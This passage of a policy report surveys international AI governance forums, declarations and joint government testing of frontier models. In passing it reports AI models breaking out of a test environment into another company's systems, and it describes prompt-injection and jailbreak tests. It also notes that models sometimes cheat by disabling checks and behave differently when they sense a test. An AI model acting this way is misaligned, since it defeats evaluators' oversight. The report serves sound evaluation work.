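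Wilkinson and colleagues include the OECD in a list of institutions that have not delivered substantial progress on global AI governance. That is fair if progress means restraining developers, but it undervalues the work of agreeing on terms. Without shared terms, two governments cannot compare their incident reports or even be sure they regulate the same thing. For an official whose main problem is interoperability, the OECD is probably the best place to start. Its major weakness is that China has no vote there, and Chinese regulators have no particular reason to use definitions their government did not help write.

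### China's new organization

China held the signing ceremony for the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. He called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

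The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

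After signing such an agreement, a country usually has to ratify it under its own law. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that work to set up the organization was continuing, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. WAICO thus had one ratification and was not yet operating nearly four months after Xi announced its creation.

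The organization's planned powers are mild. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Chinese state television, as relayed by Yicai in July, put help for developing countries first among the organization's tasks, followed by industrial cooperation and support for the UN's role. It also said that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development or stop members from working with others.

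Experts in the discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also said that it had few African participants, which AsiaOne's count contradicts. Their point about commitments looks sound, because none of the functions that Chinese officials or RCC have described would let the organization inspect a developer or delay a model.

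It could still help safety indirectly by setting a common standard for testing Chinese open-weight models before a hospital or a bank uses them, since many of its members will rely heavily on those models. If the organization's early standards deal only with compatibility and trade, officials can conclude that safety is not a serious part of its work.

### Breadth against depth

An agreement's breadth is how many different countries it includes, and its depth is how much it changes what they do. The two tend to conflict because most forums work by consensus, so adding members or subjects can shrink the agreed text. Wilkinson and colleagues note that critics made this complaint about the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, from which the panel and the Dialogue emerged.

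Commitments on frontier AI became weaker as the summits grew. At Seoul, a small group of companies accepted a condition under which they would stop developing a model. Less than two years later in New Delhi, delegates from over 100 countries could not produce a declaration that mentioned frontier models. The comparison is imperfect because companies made the promises at Seoul and governments wrote the declaration in New Delhi, but the companies' own commitments also weakened over that period.

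A small membership does not guarantee deep cooperation, however. The G7 has only seven countries, all of them democracies, and its most concrete AI commitments at Évian were on child safety, where even the Trump administration accepts some international coordination. Those commitments are worthwhile, but the G7 reached them because its members already agreed, and its small size mainly shortened the negotiation.

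A small group of governments can write a rule and then invite others to adopt it. Chatham House recommends this for technical matters such as AI watermarks and deepfake detection. It works best when outsiders gain something by joining, for instance if a developer can use one set of test results in several markets. It works much less well for burdensome restrictions, because countries that had no part in writing them will see little reason to accept them.

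### Forum shopping

Governments can also choose the forum most likely to give them the outcome they want, a practice known as forum shopping. The United States did this in 2026. It rejected global governance in New Delhi in February and sent only a working-level delegation to the UN's Dialogue in July. Between those meetings, on 25–26 June, it held its own summit in Washington for its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, and got 34 other countries to sign the statement on AI opportunity. Washington was evidently still interested in multilateral texts but preferred a forum where it could choose the participants and the subject. China decided to build WAICO for similar reasons.

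Smaller states can take advantage of this rivalry. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. In Shanghai, its president praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Neither group asked Kazakhstan to give up the other, so it could seek chips and investment from Pax Silica and training and open models from WAICO.

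With several forums available, a government can always deflect an unwelcome safety proposal by saying it prefers to discuss it elsewhere. Experts in the July discussion also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. An official can reduce these problems by proposing the same narrow measure, in the same words, in several forums. For example, a definition of a serious AI incident could go to the OECD, the UN Dialogue and WAICO. If a government rejects the definition in every forum, its real objection is not to the choice of forum.

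### Does serious cooperation need a crisis first?

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is nearly impossible under present conditions. They gave four reasons: rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, companies that know and spend far more than their regulators, and declining agreement about basic facts. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable, as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 did for nuclear safety and the financial crisis of 2007–08 did for banking rules.

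Governments have reached several agreements since then. The United States and China agreed in May to hold formal talks. In June the G7 adopted its declaration on children, and the United States obtained its statement on AI opportunity. WAICO gained its founding agreement in July. The Finnish and Norwegian proposal for a monitoring body has also attracted supporters. If Wilkinson and colleagues meant that governments would agree on nothing, they were wrong.

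The claim that the United States and China would accept enforceable limits on frontier models only after a disaster has held for its first nine months. Limited coordination in narrow domains is consistent with that claim, and none of these agreements requires a frontier developer to do anything against its wishes. WAICO comes closest to a binding instrument, but its promoters advertise its lack of constraints.

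The historical half of the argument is weaker. Looking mainly at crises makes it easy to conclude that they produce treaties and to miss rules that governments agreed in calmer times. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, for example, came before either superpower had stationed one there. Crises also quite often fail to produce good rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

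It is also unclear how bad an event would have to be to change governments' basic positions. After the shock of Mythos, the G7's leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian but did not agree on a system. The Hugging Face break-in in July drew attention to the problem but did not change any government's basic position. A larger shock might, or it might lead governments to blame each other and restrict foreign access to their models.

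Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaty texts and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. In their case studies, crisis responses worked best when governments could use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that already existed. This is a reason for officials to keep working in forums that currently produce little. Governments could use the UN panel's evidence and the OECD's incident categories as soon as a crisis began, instead of having to create them first.

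## Writing declarations, reporting schemes and treaties

Once governments have a forum, they have to choose an instrument, the form their commitment takes. It could be a declaration that leaders can sign quickly, a questionnaire that companies fill in regularly, or a treaty that parliaments have to approve. An instrument's name is a poor guide to how much it requires. Some treaties leave their parties free to do almost anything, while regulators have followed some informal standards very closely.

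### Three measures of a text

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed judging international agreements by three measures. Obligation is how far a text legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, and so how readily honest readers would agree on whether a party had complied. Delegation is how much power it gives a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rules, enforce them or settle disputes.

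A text can score high on one measure and low on the others. In 1988 a committee of bank regulators meeting in Basel agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The agreement was not a treaty and no court could enforce it, but anyone could compare a bank's capital with the 8% minimum, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was legally binding, but its wording did not rule out the Soviet missile.

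A text's legal force depends on whether its wording shows that the states meant to create legal duties. The rank of the signatories indicates little, because presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers sign non-binding declarations as well as treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them sign treaties for their countries without special authorization. The convention also defines a treaty as an agreement between states, so a text that companies sign alongside governments is almost certainly not a treaty.

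### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of frontier AI. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call.

Published copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy posted the next day, names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A slightly earlier copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names only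 six of those governments but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, which the Dutch copy omits without explanation. The Canadian copy also names four civil society groups and notes that the list is still changing.

The copies also differ in wording. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. Unlike a treaty, the Paris Declaration has no depositary, an office that keeps the authentic text and the official list of parties. The discrepancy has little practical effect, though, because none of the commitments that follow sets up any verification.

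| Subject | Who promises | Key words | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Who writes it, and by when |
| Publishing test findings in a shared public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Who decides which findings are too sensitive, and who runs the repository |
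| Meeting safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | The standards themselves |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Policymakers | "recognize the need" | What the law should be |
| Disclosing models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | To whom, when and in what detail |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Whether an evaluation has to happen |
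| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | When to use them |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Whether to create any new mechanism |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | By when |

The strongest verbs in the text, "commit" and "agree", express a political promise rather than a legal duty. A signatory that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something has not promised to do anything. For example, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained refusals, but they don't promise to prevent it.

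A strongly worded promise can also require little that is new. The declaration's toughest-sounding promise is "strict compliance" with "rigorous safety standards", but those standards are the ones that national authorities have set or recognized, so the clause adds very little to what each government already requires. A developer selling in the EU already has to obey the AI Act. In the United States the federal testing scheme is voluntary, so apart from state laws there may be little for a developer to comply with.

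Qualifications weaken the clause on independent evaluation. Developers will support such evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite any of these conditions to justify turning an evaluator away.

The most concrete promise from developers is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages is a real addition, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes open-weight models that other people have downloaded and might exclude a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers. Developers also did not specify any event that would oblige them to shut a model down. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments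 in 2024 went further on that point by promising to stop if they could not keep risks below a level they had defined.

The declaration falls furthest short of its publicity on incident reporting. Macron announced that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities, including sharing alerts after serious incidents. The signatories do say they are committed to early warning systems, but the detailed paragraph only recognizes the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration gives governments no right to be warned of another incident like the Hugging Face break-in before a company describes it in a blog post.

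The whistleblower clause is modest, but it is easy to check whether each of the nine governments has a secure channel for AI company employees to report dangers without retaliation.

The declaration delegates almost no authority. It mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which governments' AI safety institutes cooperate on testing, but gives it no task. No one has the authority to decide what "rigorous" means or to declare a signatory in breach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Scott (2026) questions how effective the declaration can be without the United States and China in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

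Neither of those governments signed, and neither did Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, so the US had evidently been invited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their own government did not. Foreign governments can therefore quote that public promise back to three of the most important American companies.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

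Seven weeks earlier, on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had launched a more ambitious text, just before the UN Security Council's meeting on AI. The text is one page long, and in it the signatories mostly say what others should do.

Published counts of the call's supporters vary. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 people at the launch, including Finland's president and prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They represent 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, plus the Commission. The Finnish announcement also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries a day later, and some accounts give 20 countries in addition to the two organizers.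 Either more governments had joined, since the text was open to further endorsements, or someone counted leaders as countries, but the published names support a count of 20.

The supporters include Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch.

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure countries in every region have access to expertise. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together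 when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The Call creates even weaker obligations than the Paris Declaration. Its main verb is "call for", and a government that calls for something has not promised to do it. The request for mandatory testing is also addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory for all of them. The text does not commit Germany or Singapore, for example, to pass a law requiring such tests.

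It is also imprecise. The thresholds have no values, and "sufficient access" could mean anything from a few weeks of querying a model to a full set of its weights. Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), but none of the three requests is to slow development.

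The Call aims for greater delegation. The institution it describes could convene governments in response to a model's capabilities rather than on a schedule, a power no existing forum has. The word "explore" allowed governments to support the idea without agreeing on the institution's budget, membership or right to inspect anything. This is a sensible way to find out who is interested, provided that someone then drafts a proposal.

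Comparing the two texts suggests what it takes to win over the missing governments. The Paris Declaration dropped mandatory testing and the new institution, and France, Britain, Japan and the companies signed it. But it did not attract more governments overall. Of the 20 countries behind the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on the Paris list a day after the signing. Some of the others may simply not have been in the meeting. Together, 24 countries supported the two texts, and it would be worth asking the 15 that signed only the Call whether they object to anything in the Paris text.

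Britain's signature is the most interesting because, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported, Britain objected to the 2025 Paris statement over its clarity and its treatment of national security. The later declaration is hardly clearer, but it addresses the security concern by covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

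### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

A reporting scheme requires companies to describe what they are doing where customers, journalists and regulators can read it, but doesn't require them to accept a limit on what they do.

The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process that Japan had started that year. The code sets out 11 actions, such as assessing risks throughout a model's life, reporting its capabilities and limitations, protecting its weights and helping users recognize AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and for about the first year no one could tell whether a company that endorsed it had changed its practices.

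The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. Twenty organizations, none of them Chinese, reported in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as companies far from the frontier of AI development, such as the Japanese telecoms firms NTT and KDDI. Although it had reported under the code, Google later stayed out of the Paris Declaration.

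The OECD analysed these reports in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). Many of the organizations described fairly elaborate tests of their systems, including attacks by their own staff to find weaknesses. The larger technology companies tended to have more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other tools for tracing AI-generated content were uncommon outside some of the large firms.

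These findings describe what companies say about themselves. The scheme has no inspector to check the answers and no penalty for not answering. Most of the questions call for descriptions, so even complete answers from two companies can be impossible to compare. Each report covers a whole organization, so a government cannot use it to learn whether a particular model is safe to release.

The scheme is still more useful than most declarations because it leaves a record. If a company reports one year that outsiders test all its major models and drops that statement the next, anyone can see the change and ask why. The OECD also has staff who read the answers, so the scheme involves a little delegation, which is more than the Paris Declaration does. The scheme would be much better for frontier safety if the OECD asked companies for checkable facts, such as the date of each outside evaluation,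 the evaluator's name and the number of serious incidents.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI. Its committee began work in 2022, and countries from outside Europe also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign.

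The convention uses the word "shall" to impose obligations on each party. Each party must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, that people harmed by an AI system can seek a remedy, and that someone assesses and reduces the risks throughout a system's life. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

The convention's exemptions greatly limit how it applies to frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply the convention's own rules or take "other appropriate measures". Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption therefore covers unreleased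 frontier models, some of which are among the most dangerous. Lawyers could disagree about whether the testing exception applies to a model that breaks out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

Precision is low too, since each party decides for itself what counts as an adequate risk assessment. On delegation, the convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, and each country must report to it within two years of joining. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court has automatic authority over them.

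These duties bind only countries that ratify the convention, and only once it is in force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after the convention opened for signature, it had none. The Council's treaty office publishes each new ratification, so its records are the first place for an official to check whether the convention is in force and whether a particular country is a party. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but looks unlikely to ratify, because his successor opposes global rules on AI.

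### Soft law or binding law?

Texts like the Paris Declaration are often called soft law, and their first advantage is speed. Leaders can agree to one in weeks and revise it as easily, whereas the convention took about two years to negotiate. If AI agents keep improving at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, the length of the tasks they can complete would double three to six times in that time.

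Soft law is also open to more kinds of participants. Companies, which hold most of the relevant information about frontier AI, can sign declarations but cannot join treaties. A US president can also endorse a declaration without asking Congress, whereas a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

This second advantage is easy to overrate. The United States refused non-binding texts in Paris in 2025 and 2026, although it signed a binding convention under a different president. The administration that refused them evidently objects to the idea of international AI rules, and softer wording does not remove that objection. It could also argue that soft law tends to become binding, because a foreign statute can adopt a voluntary standard that American companies then have to follow. The EU's AI Act, for example, more or less adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system.

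The argument for binding law is that governments and companies are more likely to comply with it. A country that ratifies a treaty usually has to change its own law, which companies must then follow and which stays in force after the leader who signed the treaty leaves office. Most of the people on the Call's list will be out of office within a few years, and their successors can ignore the text without legal consequences. Voluntary commitments by companies have a similar weakness. Several companies have still not published the safety frameworks they promised in the Seoul commitments.

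High compliance with treaties is weaker evidence that they change what states do than it looks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that states often comply because they have agreed only to what they would have done anyway, so a treaty that requires little can have a perfect compliance record. The same doubt applies to soft law, including G7 members' good scores for complying with their digital commitments.

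For now, precise wording probably matters more than legal form in agreements on frontier AI. The convention is legally binding but exempts most of what happens inside a developer's laboratory, while four of the leading American developers have published documents under the Hiroshima scheme, which is not binding. An official who can't get a treaty should spend less effort on changing "recognize" to "commit" and more on getting a number, a date or a named office into the text. Binding law becomes worth the delay when a measure, such as a limit on training, is burdensome enough that signatories will be tempted to cheat, because a promise without legal force or checks would then mostly restrain honest signatories.

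### Signs of an empty text

The clearest sign of a weak commitment is the lack of a deadline, because without one a signatory is never late. The Paris Declaration stresses the urgency of "immediate results" but sets no date for them.

Another weakness is that no one in particular is responsible. The declaration says "we" will create a public repository of test findings, but it doesn't specify which of the nine governments and nine companies will host it. If no ministry or secretariat has taken on the job within a few months, the repository probably won't be created. The Call has the same weakness, because it asks "UN member states" to explore a new institution but gives no state the duty to circulate a draft.

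The third thing to look for is follow-up. The Hiroshima scheme publishes what companies send in, and the convention, once in force, requires reports from its parties. Neither the Paris Declaration nor the Call provides for a report or a review meeting. A new text that welcomes earlier ones without stating what came of them deserves some suspicion. The Paris Declaration credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's meeting at Évian, the Security Council and the Call with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but does not record whether anyone kept the promises made at Seoul.

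A text with all these signs can still have an effect if a few signatories act on it. The nine governments in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format. Britain has an institute that already tests frontier models, so it could publish the first findings before the Geneva summit in 2027 and invite the other eight to use the same format.

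## Testing models together through government institutes

AI safety institutes are mostly responsible for carrying out the shared evaluations that governments promised in the Paris Declaration. Only four (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) of the nine governments that signed it belong in their own right to the Network of these institutes. Most institutes are technical bodies with no power over companies, but governments can use them to learn what a model can do without relying on its developer's account.

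The US and British institutes tested an Anthropic model in four ways in 2024, according to the US AI Safety Institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They asked the model questions and graded its answers. They ran it as an agent, giving it software tools and a task in a simulated environment. Scientists watched it work and judged what it understood. "Red teams" tried to jailbreak it, which means finding inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse.

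Two institutes that test models together can save money and catch each other's mistakes. They can also test models in languages that only one of them has the staff to check. But they first have to make sure that their scores are comparable.

### Why the same model gets different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They did not need Meta's permission because the model's weights are open. One part of the test was GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American one was 96.4%.

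The teams exchanged their code and logs to find out why. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. After the teams fixed both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% with no change to the model itself.

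In another part of the pilot, the teams used different prompts on purpose. The test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the text provided cannot answer, to see whether a model will make something up. Scores combine precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team gave it four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7.

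All three scores are correct. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get. A government worried about misuse should care more about the determined user, so it needs to know how hard the testers tried before it is reassured by a low score.

### From a safety network to a measurement network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments declared their intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) described the members' goal as a new phase of international cooperation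 on AI safety.

The membership has not changed since. China, India and Russia are not members, so the United States and China would have to arrange any joint testing through their own talks. Network members can still test Chinese open-weight models, but they have no routine way to compare methods with Chinese regulators.

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety institutes" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Network now presents testing mainly as a way to build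 trust in AI so that people will adopt it.

This emphasis may have made it easier for the United States to stay, because the Trump administration rejects global AI rules but has much less reason to object to better measurement. In early 2026 the Network issued a list of agreed testing practices, which NIST, the US standards agency, publicized in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

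The new emphasis also has a drawback, because the Network's first full guidance leaves out the tests that reveal most about the dangers of frontier AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July 2026, covers tests of a model's abilities that software can grade. It omits red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

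### What the joint exercises found

| Exercise | Institutes taking part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Second, early 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages |
| Third, July 2025 | All members except the United States | Two unnamed models in each half | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges |
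| Bilateral, published 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed models | 12 office and personal tasks involving sensitive data |

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that most other languages lagged slightly behind English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of at least one model's answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

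The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers, which is much cheaper than using people. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning. An institute that relied on this grader alone could therefore have overstated how safe the models were.

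The third exercise moved on to agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver. In the half led by Singapore, each agent was given 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and others were harmless but involved a file with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across the languages, the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. The two AI graders did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

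Canada's institute, which studied the Farsi results, noticed that a model can seem safe because it is incompetent. The agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. The institute expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. Three members ran two open-weight models on 119 practice challenges, normally ten times each, and changed one setting at a time to see how it affected the results. Chance strongly affected the results too. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, so a single run could easily have been misleading. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

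Some failures were probably the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test machine in 40% of one model's failed attempts on the easier set and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model did worse at high temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They name Model E in their analysis but Model F in their recommendations, so an institute that wanted to reuse the finding would have to check the data.

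South Korea and Singapore then ran a more difficult experiment on testing methods. They agreed on 12 realistic tasks, three models and an AI grader, but each built its own testing software. In one task, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send all the attendees a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its employer was considering suing the other company. Each institute ran each task ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs.

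In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) counted how often an agent did everything both correctly and safely. On the six tasks Singapore designed, Model B did so in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software but only 35.0% with Korea's. Baek and colleagues took such differences as a sign that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software.

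The two institutes' results were closer for the other five combinations of model and task set, differing by no more than five percentage points. Almost all of Model B's gap came from how well it completed the tasks, since on those tasks it was fully safe in 100% of runs on one system and 98.3% on the other. Both institutes would have told their ministers that Model B was the safest of the three, but they would have disagreed about how useful it was.

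The exercise also showed why institutes should score safety and ability separately. In a customer service task run on Singapore's software, two of the models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but none of their runs were fully safe.

### Bilateral agreements and unreleased models

The Network has not reported testing an unreleased model in any of its joint exercises. Access to unreleased models has come through arrangements between pairs of governments. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. The UK AI Security Institute announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart soon afterwards, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Two governments can agree on security rules faster than ten can, and a company has to trust fewer people with its model.

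In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. OpenAI gave them access to o1 for a limited period and received their findings before releasing the model on 5 December. The American institute brought in experts from the National Security Agency for the hacking tests and from the National Institutes of Health for the biology tests, expertise that few private evaluators could get.

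The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of o1, according to the US AI Safety Institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This let them test more in the time they had, but it made their results hard to combine. On 40 public hacking challenges, the US institute found that o1 did better than the best older model, solving 45% compared with 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and found that o1 did worse than the best older model on those at apprentice level, solving 36% compared with 46%.

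Claude's ranking had also differed between the two institutes' hacking tests, but in the opposite direction. It scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American test (32.5% against 35%) and above it in the British one (36% against 29%). The institutes warned that small differences might be noise, and the 2.5-point gap on the American test is a single challenge. Still, if they had shared even a few private challenges, they could have worked out whether the disagreement came from the tasks or from the way they ran the model.

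Other governments learned little from the tests in time to use it. The institutes published their summaries 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. Both times, the British institute withheld all its biology results. This is a sensible precaution with dangerous information, but it left other countries with only the American biology results.

### Running a joint test

Governments that test a model together should agree on the question the test will answer. France's institute recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. A government deciding whether to warn its hospitals about a model needs to know the most a skilled attacker could do with it, while a ministry that wants to use the model needs to know how it usually behaves. The partners should also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including its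 filters and tools.

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, but these models lag behind the frontier. Any customer can use a released closed model, but the developer controls how it runs. Access before release is the most useful and the hardest to get. The partners should settle in writing which version they will receive and for how long, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and whether they may show each other the results. The version can affect those results. The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

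Under the Network's guidance, testers should always grade answers the same way, but they can vary the prompts if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another underperform. Testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and keep the rest unseen for the final score. Otherwise they may fit their prompts to those particular questions and overestimate the model's ability.

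The partners also have to choose between one shared set of software and two independent ones. Shared software gives more comparable numbers, but a bug in it will distort every partner's results. Independent software costs more but can expose such bugs, as it did in the pilot. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test on shared software and repeat a small part on independent software.

A small trial run will catch many faults before they become harder to fix. Testers should also read samples of the transcripts, because models sometimes cheat by looking up the answers online or disabling the checks they are supposed to pass. A model may also behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is a test. The model's output does not always mention this, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often it happens.

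The pilot's participants could explain their different scores only because they had kept full logs and were willing to share them. A partner that shares only its final score offers little check. People should regrade a sample of the runs an AI grader has marked, as South Korea and Singapore did with 10% of theirs.

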